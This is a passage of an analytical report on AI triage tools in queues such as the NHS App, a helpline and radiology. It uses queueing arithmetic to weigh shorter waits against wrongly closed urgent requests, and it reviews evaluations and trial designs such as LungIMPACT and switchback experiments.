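### The plan for the NHS App

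England is about to test this on a large scale. In July 2026 NHS England announced that an AI triage tool in the NHS App would reach more than 200,000 people within 12 months and all users by April 2028. The first users will be in London, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). The tool asks follow-up questions, then either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians the information to set priorities. Patients can still phone their practice.

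The case for NHS England's AI triage tool rests on a pilot at a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* reports 29 per cent fewer people queuing on the telephone and no loss of patient satisfaction. By Little's law, 16 per cent fewer calls and a 16 per cent shorter wait would together produce that fall. The missing calls might have become online requests. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from telephone to online, or whether the practice's total workload fell.

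According to HTN, a clinician reviews the AI's summary before the practice contacts the patient. If this happens for every request, the tool removes little work and adds a summary to read, and those clinicians would also have to handle any growth in demand.

Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises health leaders' concerns about privacy, patients who struggle with technology, and thin evidence for productivity gains. In a survey by the Health Foundation, a think tank, 49 per cent of respondents said they would use the feature. *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, an opinion article from the BMJ Group, argues that spending on this scale should meet evidence standards like those for new medicines. NHS England's answer is partly financial. One of its directors said in March that "the money isn't there" to meet demand in the old ways, according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’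 AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. The shortage of money is a good reason to try the tool, but it also makes total workload the most important result.

The independent evaluation now under way will not measure any rise in demand. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) plan interviews, workshops and visits to practices, and expect to finish by the end of January 2027, about halfway through the first phase. Their May protocol ruled out a focus on metrics. The July version, *The use of artificial intelligence to support navigation and triage*, adds a monitoring framework that will suggest types of indicator for local services, including the effect on operations, but others will have to collect the data. A separate Manchester study of another AI triage system, Patchs, is expected to include 226,821 patients,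 but it focuses mainly on the accuracy and fairness of the AI's decisions.

### Estimating the response

A service can measure how its own demand responds to easier access by counting contacts across every channel for equal periods before and after the AI arrives. The count should include abandoned calls, online forms, visits in person, and AI sessions that ended without an answer.

| | Before the AI | With the AI |
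|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 1,000 | 710 |
| Chats with the AI | 0 | 424 |
| All contacts | 1,000 | 1,134 |
| Of which, returns after the AI closed a request | 0 | 64 |
| Requests, leaving out those returns | 1,000 | 1,070 |

Telephone calls fell by 29 per cent, but total contacts rose by 13 per cent. The model should use the 7 per cent rise in requests, because the 9.4 minutes per request already allow for people who return after an AI answer. With that increase, the formula gives a mean wait of 267 minutes, almost an hour longer than before the AI was introduced.

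Some of the 7 per cent growth might have happened anyway. English general practices provided 2.2 per cent more appointments in the year to February 2026, according to NHS England's *Record GP access figures* (2026), and a practice that compared itself only with its own past could attribute that rise to its new software. Comparing the growth with that of similar services without the AI largely removes this problem. Such services are getting harder to find because another AI triage tool, Smart Triage, already handles bookings through the NHS App for more than a million patients, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. The count also needs to continue for many months, because people take time to learn that a service has become easier to reach.

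The service could find duplicates among the 70 extra requests by matching names and dates across channels. It could then ask a random sample of the other callers what they would have done without the AI, and have an adviser judge how much help each needed. If most of these callers had a serious problem and had previously given up, the line is helping more people, though more slowly. If most of the extra requests were duplicates, a message confirming that somebody has received the request might remove many of them at almost no cost.

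None of these counts exist before the AI goes live, so the forecast should cover a range of growth rates, from zero to at least the 23 per cent gap between practices with few and many online forms. For the advice line, a manager could report that the AI cuts the wait from 210 minutes to 104 if demand stays the same, that the gain disappears at 5.7 per cent growth, and that the queue becomes unstable at 12 per cent. The 12 per cent limit is 1 / 0.893 − 1, so it applies to a team of any size whose load with the AI is 0.893.

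## Adding up the harm

The advice line's forecast of a 104-minute wait instead of a 210-minute one leaves out the people whose requests the AI should not have closed. Weighing the harm to them against the shorter wait requires a common unit. Wang and Rachev use expected monetary loss, but for a helpline or a clinic, minutes of delay to an urgent request are easier to discuss.

In Wang and Rachev's model, the cost of the queue depends on how many people are waiting but not on who they are, and nobody gives up. A service that triages people needs to keep groups apart and count those who leave:

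total harm = sum over groups of [number of people × (share served × harm of their wait + share wrongly closed × harm of a wrong closure + share unserved × harm of getting no help)]

A group is any set of people for whom delay and error do similar harm. The three shares add up to 1. The service calculates the total harm for the same people, once with the AI and once without.

Suppose the advice line receives 1,000 requests at a load of 0.95, and 100 of them are urgent. Suppose also that harm rises in proportion to waiting time, that a minute's wait does one-twentieth as much harm to a non-urgent caller as to an urgent one, and that no caller gives up waiting. Wrongly closing an urgent request is assumed to do as much harm as delaying it by 48 hours (2,880 minutes).

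| Harm, in minutes of urgent delay | Without the AI | With the AI, 2% of urgent requests wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent callers' waits | 100 × 210 = 21,000 | 98 × 104 = 10,190 |
| Non-urgent callers' waits | 900 × 210 / 20 = 9,450 | 900 × 104 / 20 = 4,680 |
| Wrongly closed urgent requests | 0 | 2 × 2,880 = 5,760 |
| Total | 30,450 | 20,630 |

Total harm falls by about a third. The second column slightly overstates the harm, because callers don't wait when the AI settles their simple questions.

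It might seem more natural to ask how many people the AI makes worse off. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show why that can fail when there are more than two options. They use three tuberculosis treatments to show that comparing each person's outcome with what would have happened under another treatment can rank the treatments in a circle. The same thing can happen with queues. Here are three callers' waits, in minutes, under three ways of running a line:

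| | Caller 1 | Caller 2 | Caller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Plan B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Plan C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Moving from A to B makes two of the three callers wait longer. So does moving from B to C, and so does moving from C back to A. A manager comparing two AI products and no AI in this way could keep switching forever. Sawant and Stensrud recommend calculating an expected total for each plan separately, which avoids this cycle. Here the totals are equal.

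Blame is another reason people disagree about the total harm. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a clinician who misses a cancer that she would have found without the AI. Reviewers later ask how she could have missed it, and the hospital treats the error as far worse than an ordinary one. A hospital may have to take blame seriously, but it should count it separately from harm to patients. A missed cancer does the patient no more harm when software misses it than when a tired doctor does, and a manager who inflates the harm of AI errors may reject a system that would have helped callers.

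### The break-even miss rate

The break-even miss rate is the one at which the AI leaves total harm unchanged. The cautious way to calculate it counts urgent callers only, so that shorter waits for other people cannot pay for the misses. If K is the harm of one wrong closure in minutes, the two totals are equal when

(1 − miss rate) × wait with AI + miss rate × K = wait without AI,

which gives

break-even miss rate = (wait without AI − wait with AI) / (K − wait with AI).

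At a load of 0.95 and a K of 48 hours, this is (210 − 104) / (2,880 − 104), or 3.8 per cent.

At a load of 0.6, the same AI cuts the wait from 16.6 minutes to 16.1. Saving half a minute is worth very little, so the limit is about 0.02 per cent, or one urgent request in 5,000. The table covers a range of loads and levels of harm from a wrong closure.

| Load without the AI | Wait without and with AI (minutes) | K = 12 hours | K = 24 hours | K = 48 hours | K = 1 week |
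|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16.6 → 16.1 | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 0.8 | 44 → 38 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 0.9 | 100 → 68 | 4.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 210 → 104 | 17% | 8.0% | 3.8% | 1.1% |

Doubling K roughly halves the limit on the miss rate, so a service that cannot decide whether K should be one day or two is uncertain about the limit by a factor of two. Load matters much more. With K at 48 hours, the limit grows about 200-fold as load rises from 0.6 to 0.95. Below a load of about 0.47, no miss rate is low enough, because the AI makes the wait slightly longer. Return contacts make the adviser's work more uneven, and there is hardly any congestion to relieve.

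The limit also falls to zero if extra demand uses up the gain, which happens when 5.7 per cent more requests bring the wait back to 210 minutes. A limit of zero may be too harsh, since it ignores the benefit to the extra callers. If those callers used to give up, the harm to unserved people has fallen, and the sum should include that reduction.

Counting non-urgent callers' time raises the limit. If there are nine non-urgent callers for each urgent one, and their minutes count a twentieth as much, the limit at a load of 0.95 rises from 3.8 to 5.6 per cent. If every minute counted equally, the limit would be 38 per cent, and the service could wrongly close more than a third of its urgent requests because it spared enough other people a couple of hours on hold. Few people would accept that, so the weight on non-urgent time needs as much thought as K.

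### What the measured miss rates mean

The errors triage software makes give some support for a K of 48 hours. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52 per cent), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department at once. A patient who followed that advice would get care a day or two late.

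But the 52 per cent miss rate should not go straight into the formula, because the 64 responses came from only four cases. Two were of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool had no misses in 128 responses. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then gave the four cases to six other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The miss rate was 17 per cent with the original prompt, which required a single-letter answer, and 50 per cent when the models answered in ordinary prose.

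All of the misses in prose answers were recommendations to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present. Such a miss delays care by perhaps several hours, not 48. The miss rate and K must therefore use the same definition of a miss. A strict definition counts more misses, but each does less harm on average.

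Studies of real patients have the same difficulty. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four studies that met its criteria, all of rule-based tools. Rates of under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than a clinician's, ranged from 2 to 17.2 per cent. Most of these are shares of all assessments, whereas the break-even rate is a share of urgent requests. For example, a Dutch app wrongly told 14 of 126 people that they need not call a doctor, which is 11 per cent of the whole group but 16 per cent of those whom a nurse thought should call.

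At 16 per cent, an AI on the advice line would break even at a load of 0.95 if a wrong closure were as bad as 13 hours of delay. Thirteen hours may be reasonable for the Dutch app, since none of the 14 had life-threatening symptoms, but it would be far too lenient for a crisis line. None of the four studies followed patients to find out what harm the errors did, so K remains a matter of judgement.

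Newer general-purpose chatbots also miss more than 3.8 per cent in at least one hard test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how often three chatbots underestimated the urgency of 50 high-risk respiratory questions: ChatGPT-5.5 did so on 4 (8 per cent), Gemini 3.5 Flash on 8 and Grok 4.1 on 11. With 50 answers each, the true rates could be much higher or lower. At 8 per cent, the advice line would break even with K at 24 hours.

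### Misses among the most urgent

An average miss rate can be acceptable even when the harm from particular misses is not. Suppose that 10 of every 100 urgent callers are in immediate danger, so wrongly closing one of their requests is as bad as a week's delay. For the other 90, it is as bad as a 12-hour delay. For simplicity, a minute on hold counts equally for all 100. The AI wrongly closes two requests in every 100.

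| Harm per 100 urgent callers, in minutes | No AI | Misses spread evenly | Both misses among the 10 in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 21,000 | 10,190 | 10,190 |
| Wrong closures | 0 | 3,310 | 20,160 |
| Total | 21,000 | 13,500 | 30,350 |

Total harm falls by 36 per cent in one case and rises by 45 per cent in the other, although the AI accuracy and the wait are the same in both.

Errors seem to concentrate in some dangerous cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health sorted semi-urgent cases correctly 93 per cent of the time and urgent ones 77 per cent, but emergencies only 48 per cent. The emergencies it missed were those in which the patient can still talk in full sentences and the danger lies in how the illness will develop. In their tests of messages about suicidal thoughts, a banner offering crisis support appeared more reliably for people who had not thought of a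 method than for those who had. Four emergency cases are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern is enough reason for a service to estimate misses separately for its most urgent callers, even if it has to seek out those cases because they are rare.

### When the freed time is not kept

The calculations so far assume that the service keeps all the adviser time the AI frees, which is 6 per cent at a load of 0.95. Suppose a manager sees the load fall to 0.893 and gives the adviser other duties for 6 per cent of the week. The load returns to 0.95, but the wait rises to 251 minutes, compared with the original 210, because the requests still reaching the adviser are longer and more uneven than the old mixture. Even an AI that never made a mistake would then raise total harm.

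| Capacity cut | Load with the AI | Mean wait (minutes) | Break-even miss rate, K = 48 hours | Load if the AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 104 | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| 3% | 0.921 | 148 | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| 5.1% | 0.941 | 210 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6% | 0.950 | 251 | none | 1.01 |

The waiting times are based on the assumption that a cut makes every request take proportionally longer, which is reasonable for one adviser with less time. A cut of just over 5 per cent cancels the whole benefit. It can still be defensible if the money saved prevents more harm elsewhere, but the total then has to include the harm prevented there.

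Headcount can also understate what a service loses. Bartolucci and Vivo define capacity as the attention of the few people who can review difficult work and correct errors, which is usually scarcer than staff hours in general. If those people leave, a 6 per cent cut in payroll may be a much larger cut in capacity.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut capacity on a forecast of this kind at the end of July 2025, when it announced that 45 customer-service roles were redundant. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the bank said a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

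The union disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. It also says that the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not be open about call volumes. In August the bank withdrew the redundancies and apologised. A spokesperson told the Australian technology publication Information Age that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

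Both sides may have been right about the calls. The bot could have been taking 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have answered, while the total rose for other reasons. In that case, the redundancies were wrong even though the bot was useful.

The claimed saving also looks small for 45 jobs. At 37.5 paid hours a week, 45 full-time staff work about 1,690 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. Even if staff spend only 60 per cent of their paid time on calls, each call would have to take half an hour to account for the cut. Some of the roles may have been part-time, or the bank may have counted on other savings. But dividing the hours cut by the requests removed is a quick check, and a manager should be able to explain the result.

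The case is weak evidence about voice bots in general. The union had jobs to defend, and the bank did not say publicly that its bot had failed. The reversal was also narrow, since the 45 roles were under 2 per cent of the bank's contact-centre staff, which Information Age puts at about 2,400. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the bank is expected to have shed 1,000 jobs across the business by the end of 2026. Withdrawing a cut also doesn't always restore the capacity. The 45 staff could keep their roles, move within the bank or take the redundancy payment, and ITPro reports that one who had worked there for 25 years, and had helped to test the chatbot's responses, chose not to return.

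Keeping the staff for several months after the AI goes live, and letting numbers fall as people leave, would cost the bank some wages. Cutting staff sooner at a helpline with a load of 0.95 would risk the entire gain on a forecast that is wrong if demand grows by 6 per cent.

### When the AI fails for everyone at once

Software tends to fail for every caller at once, unlike staff, who fall ill on different days. If the advice line has kept its capacity, an outage returns the load to 0.95 and callers wait as long as they did before the AI. If it has cut capacity by 6 per cent, the load rises to 1.01 and the queue grows until the outage ends.

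For this line, an outage adds little to the damage the cut has already done, because the backlog grows by less than a minute of work per hour. Outages become dangerous with larger cuts. Suppose an AI removes some share of the work and the service cuts capacity to match, keeping the load at 0.95. An outage raises the load, and if we ignore random variation and callers who give up, the backlog grows each hour by that higher load minus 1. After the outage, it shrinks by only 0.05 of an hour per hour.

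| Work the AI removes, with capacity cut to match | Load during an outage | Backlog per adviser after eight hours | Working time needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.01 | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 30% | 1.36 | 2.9 hours | 57 hours |
| 50% | 1.90 | 7.2 hours | 144 hours |

In practice many callers would hang up, and their requests would go unserved. A service that automates half its work therefore needs a plan for when the AI stops working, such as calling in staff from other departments or playing a recorded message telling people with non-urgent requests to ring tomorrow.

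An AI can also fail everyone while it is still running. Suppose that a service gets 27 urgent requests a day and its AI wrongly closes 1 per cent of them over a year. The errors may be spread out, at about one every four days, or the AI may make none until a bad update causes it to close every urgent request for three or four days. Either way, it misses about 100 people, but in the second case they all need help in the same week, from staff who are busy with the usual calls. Staff would notice the second kind of failure sooner if somebody looked at closed requests every day.

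### "Better than no answer"

The strongest case for accepting an AI with a high miss rate is that many people currently get nothing. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use chatbots such as ChatGPT for support, argues that "an imperfect system is better than nothing". It notes that one in ten people wait 251 days or longer for mental health care, and that its participants chose chatbots knowing the risks. It compares chatbots with rapid COVID-19 tests, which are less accurate than laboratory tests but quick and easy to distribute. On this view, an AI that misses one urgent caller in ten is better than leaving calls unanswered, which misses all of them.

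The argument is strong for a person who would otherwise have got nothing. Whether it justifies putting an AI in front of a whole service depends on how many such people there are. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* reports that in Nevada in 2025, callers hung up before anyone answered on 11.3 per cent of contacts. The state's own centres answered 81.2 per cent, and the rest presumably went to backup centres elsewhere. So without an AI, roughly 89 contacts in 100 would reach a person.

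Suppose talking to the AI is worth a fifth as much to a caller as talking to a counsellor. Giving it to the 11 callers who would have hung up is then worth 2.2 conversations with a counsellor. Each of the other 89 whom the AI keeps from a counsellor loses the equivalent of 0.8 of a conversation, so the gain is gone once the AI has done this to about three of them. If the AI is worth half as much as a counsellor, the gain is gone after 11 of them. The helpline could get nearly all of the gain without this loss by offering the AI only to people on hold and letting them keep their place in the queue while they use it.

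When many people go unserved, they account for most of the total harm. Suppose callers to the line are willing to wait 30 minutes on average, and an AI removes enough work to reduce the load from 1.1 to 0.9. The average wait falls by less than two minutes, which alone would offset the harm of wrongly closing about 0.06 per cent of urgent requests. But the share of callers who give up falls from 31 to 25 per cent. If giving up harms an urgent caller as much as being wrongly turned away by the AI, at 48 hours each, the AI can wrongly close 7.7 per cent of urgent requests before total harm rises.

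The two may not be equally badly off, though. Someone who hangs up knows they haven't been helped and may ring again or go to hospital, while someone an AI has told not to worry may stay at home. If giving up is as bad as 24 hours of delay and a wrong answer is as bad as 48, the limit drops to 3.3 per cent. An AI that said plainly what it could not judge and how to reach a person would narrow this difference.

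Some clinicians' objections are about what happens later. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* says the argument that AI improves access has "real force" but is incomplete, because access to an unvalidated tool is not the same as access to appropriate care. It would accept weaker evidence for low-risk support than for diagnosis, treatment or crisis work. *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, an article on nursing ethics, warns that managers may take a chatbot's partial success as proof that people have enough support, when it is a sign of unmet demand. The chatbot then handles the demand that would have justified hiring, and nurses deal with the unmet needs that come back.

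Without the AI, callers this month may get no answer, but by next year the service might have hired two more counsellors. If the AI makes that hiring less likely, some of its callers should be compared with people who got a counsellor late, and the much lower limit for delay applies to them. A service can reduce the problem by continuing to report how many people asked for a person and did not get one, whatever the AI did for them.

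### Who bears the harm

Total harm can fall while one group's harm rises. Suppose the AI on the advice line wrongly closes 2 per cent of urgent requests from nine-tenths of callers, but 12 per cent from the other tenth, perhaps because it misunderstands their accent or they write in a second language. The average is 3 per cent, below the limit of 3.8 per cent. The table gives the harm per urgent caller, in minutes of delay, with K at 48 hours.

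| | No AI | AI for everyone | Callers the AI misreads go straight to the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers the AI understands well | 210 | 159 | 164 |
| Callers it often misreads | 210 | 437 | 109 |
| All urgent callers | 210 | 187 | 159 |

With the AI for everyone, the average improves and the smaller group's harm more than doubles.

A service can reasonably defend this kind of trade when nobody can tell beforehand whom the AI will misread. Each caller then faces the same small risk in exchange for a shorter wait, and most would probably accept it. Every way of running a queue makes somebody wait, prioritisation makes some patients wait longer for the sake of others, and a service that refused any change that hurt anyone could never change. But this defence fails when the service can predict who will lose. If the AI tends to misread people with a particular accent, their risk was always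 higher than the average, and the time other callers save does not compensate them.

The last column suggests that the dilemma is often avoidable. Sending the smaller group straight to the adviser adds five minutes to the wait, because the AI removes less work, but it lowers both that group's harm and the total. The service can do this without guessing who belongs to the group, by letting every caller ask for a person at the start and passing on any request the AI is unsure it has understood. More callers than that tenth would probably ask, so the wait would grow by more than five minutes.

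Hardly anyone has measured these differences. Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed four studies, and none compared errors between social groups, although three had recorded patients' sex and age. Ramaswamy and colleagues made this comparison and found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0 per cent of cases when the patient was Black and 14.3 per cent when the patient was white. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from 8 percentage points fewer misses among Black patients to 14 more. At a K of 48 hours, a gap of 14 points would be equivalent to nearly seven hours of delay for each urgent caller in the group, several times what the AI saves.

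The safety rule in Wang and Rachev's model would not catch such a gap. It limits the expected cost of errors over all the cases that software decides, so a service could satisfy it even if every error fell on the same people. Calculating a separate break-even rate for each group, and requiring the AI to stay below all of them, fixes this problem. Estimating each group's miss rate requires enough confirmed urgent requests from that group, so small services may have to pool their data with others.

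Price can also decide who bears the errors. The payments company Klarna, which once claimed that its AI did the work of about 700 customer-service agents, has started hiring people again. ITPro reports that its chief executive imagines customers choosing between basic support from an AI and a premium service with human staff. That may be harmless when a parcel is late. In a benefits office or a clinic, all the wrong closures would fall on people who could not pay for the premium service, and many of them would be the people with the most to lose from a wrong closure.

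## Testing the forecast in a live service

Sending a random half of a service's requests through AI triage and comparing the two halves does not reliably show the software's effect, because both halves share a queue. When the AI saves an adviser's time, callers in the comparison group also get through sooner, and when it moves some scans forward, it pushes the comparison group's scans back. The same method works for drugs because one patient's tablet has no effect on another patient.

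### Randomising individual requests

At a load of 0.95, the advice line's mean wait is 210 minutes without the AI and 104 minutes when the AI takes every request first. Suppose a trial gives the AI to a random half of callers. The average request then takes 9.7 minutes of the adviser's time, halfway between 10.0 without the AI and 9.4 with it, which lowers the load to 0.92. Callers who queue for the adviser wait 138 minutes on average in both groups, so comparing the two groups shows no effect on waiting.

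Prioritisation produces a different error. The last two rows of the table use the standard QuCAD example, with one radiologist at a load of 0.8 who interrupts other readings to read flagged scans. All figures are average waits in minutes.

| | No AI | AI for everyone | Real effect | Trial, AI group | Trial, comparison group | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers who queue for the adviser | 210 | 104 | −106 | 138 | 138 | 0 |
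| Urgent scans | 40 | 4 | −36 | 3 | 44 | −41 |
| Non-urgent scans | 40 | 44 | +4 | 39 | 44 | −5 |

The trial exaggerates the benefit to urgent patients. It also suggests that non-urgent patients would wait five minutes less, but a full launch would make them wait four minutes more. Patients in the comparison group wait longer because their scans sit behind every scan that the AI flags, and none of their own can move forward.

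In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) used this kind of design in an Istanbul department that receives about 3,000 visits a day. Nurses triaged 6,000 patients with the AI system Infermedica and 6,000 with each of two standard methods. The AI group had the shortest waits and the lowest complication rate, at 4.4 per cent compared with 7.2 and 10.3 per cent. But all 18,000 patients were in the same department at the same time, so anyone who moved ahead under one method delayed patients triaged under the others. Part of the difference may therefore be harm that the trial did to the comparison groups. Boğa also describes the study as both randomised and observational, and warns against drawing causal conclusions from it.

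Individual randomisation can still be useful when combined with a queueing model. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) studies a single-server queue whose customers see the price and the length of the line before deciding whether to join. Raising the price has a direct effect, because fewer people join a line of any given length, and an indirect effect, because the shorter line attracts people who would otherwise have left. Randomising the price customer by customer measures only the direct effect. Li and colleagues prove that the total effect on the number served can be calculated from the direct effect at each queue length and the share of time the queue spends at each length. In their model, this estimate is at least as accurate in the long run as comparing arrivals under the two prices.

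Their formula assumes that every customer takes the same average time to serve, which is false when an AI removes the simple requests. The advice line can apply the same idea with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. A trial on half the callers would measure adviser time per request in each group (10.0 and 9.4 minutes) and the mean squared handling times, and the formula would convert these into waits of 210 and 104 minutes. The Alibaba trial measured similar inputs, chat length and return contacts. The measurements must be precise, because if the true figure were 9.6 minutes instead of 9.4, the wait would be 129 minutes. Staff may also check the AI's work differently in a trial, when the queue is longer than it would be after a full launch.

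### Switching the whole service on and off

A switchback experiment turns the AI on and off for everyone in alternating blocks of time. Agricultural researchers used such designs by the 1940s, and ride-hailing and delivery companies use them now. Everyone is in the same group at any moment, so nobody in the comparison group benefits from the AI directly. The problem is carry-over, because each block starts with the queue left by the previous one.

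Suppose an adviser receives 66 minutes of work an hour without the AI and 48 with it. The backlog then grows by six minutes an hour without the AI, and the adviser can clear 12 minutes of backlog an hour with it. Suppose also that the line is open eight hours a day, each day of short blocks begins without the AI, and the queue empties overnight.

| Length of each block | Average backlog, AI off (minutes) | Average backlog, AI on (minutes) | Difference |
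|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Whole day | 24 | 0 | 24 |

With hourly switching, the measured difference is only a sixteenth of the real one. Switching by whole days gives the right answer, but four working weeks contain only 20 days, compared with 160 one-hour blocks, so a few unusual days can distort the result. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes this trade-off as central to designing such experiments.

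The right block length depends on how quickly a queue forgets its past. For one adviser with exponential handling times and callers who never hang up, the effect of a disturbance eventually shrinks by 63 per cent every

1 / (calls the adviser can handle per hour × (1 − √load)²) hours.

With ten-minute calls, that is about two hours at a load of 0.5, 15 hours at 0.8 and 260 hours at 0.95. A switchback experiment at a load of 0.95 would need blocks lasting months. Blocks can be much shorter when callers give up waiting. If callers' patience averages 30 minutes, the difference in queue length shrinks by at least 63 per cent every half hour, and day-long blocks are long enough.

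*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) proposes tests of whether having the AI on or off more than a chosen number of periods ago still affects current results. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that carry-over lasts at least that long, but failing to reject it doesn't prove that carry-over has ended. Li and colleagues also analyse a design that switches only when the queue reaches a set length, such as zero, which an overloaded line may never reach during the day.

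Return contacts also carry over from one day to another, which makes the AI look better than it is. Suppose the advice line switches the AI on and off by the day, and people whose requests it closed come back evenly on both kinds of day. Half of the AI's return contacts then arrive when it is off, so each new request takes 8.95 minutes of adviser time on AI days and 10.45 on the others. The AI seems to save 14 per cent of the work when it really saves 6 per cent. The service can correct the work figures by counting each return contact on the day of the original request, but the extra calls will still have lengthened the queue on days without the AI.

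Staff can also respond to a block before it starts. A radiologist who knows the AI will be on tomorrow might leave routine scans until then. Randomizing the blocks and telling staff about them late reduces this, but causes more disruption.

### The LungIMPACT trial

LungIMPACT, the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, randomised weekdays at five English hospital trusts from July 2023 to December 2024. According to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, five days in each fortnight were randomly assigned to prioritisation. The AI marked possible abnormalities on every chest X-ray throughout the trial, and the person writing the report could see the marks. On prioritisation days, it also alerted staff to abnormal X-rays so that they could report them at once. The trial therefore tested only the effect of reordering the X-rays, and provides little evidence on how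 using AI compares with not using it.

It covered 93,326 X-rays, and 558 patients were diagnosed with lung cancer. The table gives median times from the X-ray.

| Time until | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

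Only the time to report differed by more than chance would explain. The saving of thirteen hours is about 1 per cent of 46 days, so anyone with a map of the pathway could have predicted that the time to diagnosis would hardly change. The team had planned the trial to detect a saving of ten days. In the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, Woznitza said that the bottleneck is what follows the report, such as the CT appointment and the clinic slot. Only 477 CT scans took place within the 72 hours that the national pathway allows. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results straight to a same-day CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although that study included only 49 cancers.

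Even the 13-hour figure may overstate the benefit. Reports took more than a day, so X-rays from days with and without prioritisation shared a backlog, and an alert on Tuesday could move a patient ahead of those X-rayed on Monday. In the QuCAD example above, scans in the AI group wait 36 minutes on average and those in the comparison group 44, although prioritising every scan would leave the overall average at 40. A median can also fall when waits become more uneven. Neither problem weakens the result for diagnosis, because a shared backlog would make prioritisation look better than it is and the trial still found no significant gain.

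Checking the AI for errors also took a lot of work in the trial. The software and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, and experts reviewed 26,505 of them. Their recommendations for action add up to 4,994 cases, or 19 per cent of those reviewed. The abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. In 53 patients later diagnosed with cancer, the AI had marked an abnormality and the report had not. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both had found something abnormal.

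### Randomised sites and staggered roll-outs

Assigning whole hospitals or call centres to the AI avoids a shared queue, as long as patients and staff don't move between them. The cost is the number of sites. People at one site have similar outcomes, so each extra person adds less information than a person somewhere new. The usual correction is

effective sample = people / (1 + (people per site − 1) × share of variation that lies between sites).

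ESTEEM, the telephone-triage trial, had 21,000 patients at 42 practices, an average of 500 per practice. If 2 per cent of the variation in an outcome lay between practices, those patients would provide as much information as about 1,900 independent patients. For waiting times, the figure could easily be 20 per cent because everyone at a practice shares a queue, and the 21,000 patients would then provide as much information as about 210. Recruiting more patients at the same practices would hardly help, and recruiting more sites is slow. *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the ISRCTN register entry for the LungIMPACT trial, lists a plan for eight trusts over 12 months, but the trial ended up with five over 17 months.

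In a staggered roll-out, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the AI, in random order. Each site's results are compared with its own earlier results and with those of sites still waiting in the same month. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of this kind at four hospitals in the Houston area. The software looks for a blocked large artery on a brain scan and alerts the whole stroke team by phone. The researchers decided against randomising individual patients because staff unsure whether an alert would come might have delayed care.

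The hospitals switched on the alerts six weeks apart. Among 243 patients who had surgery to remove a clot, the time from arrival to the start of surgery fell by 11.2 minutes, with a plausible range of 4 to 18. Adjusting for the month of the trial barely changed the estimate, to 11.3 minutes, but widened the range to between half a minute and 22 minutes. The adjustment matters because most patients without the AI came early in the trial and most patients with it came late. There were only four hospitals, some doctors worked at several of them, and the academic hospital went last by choice.

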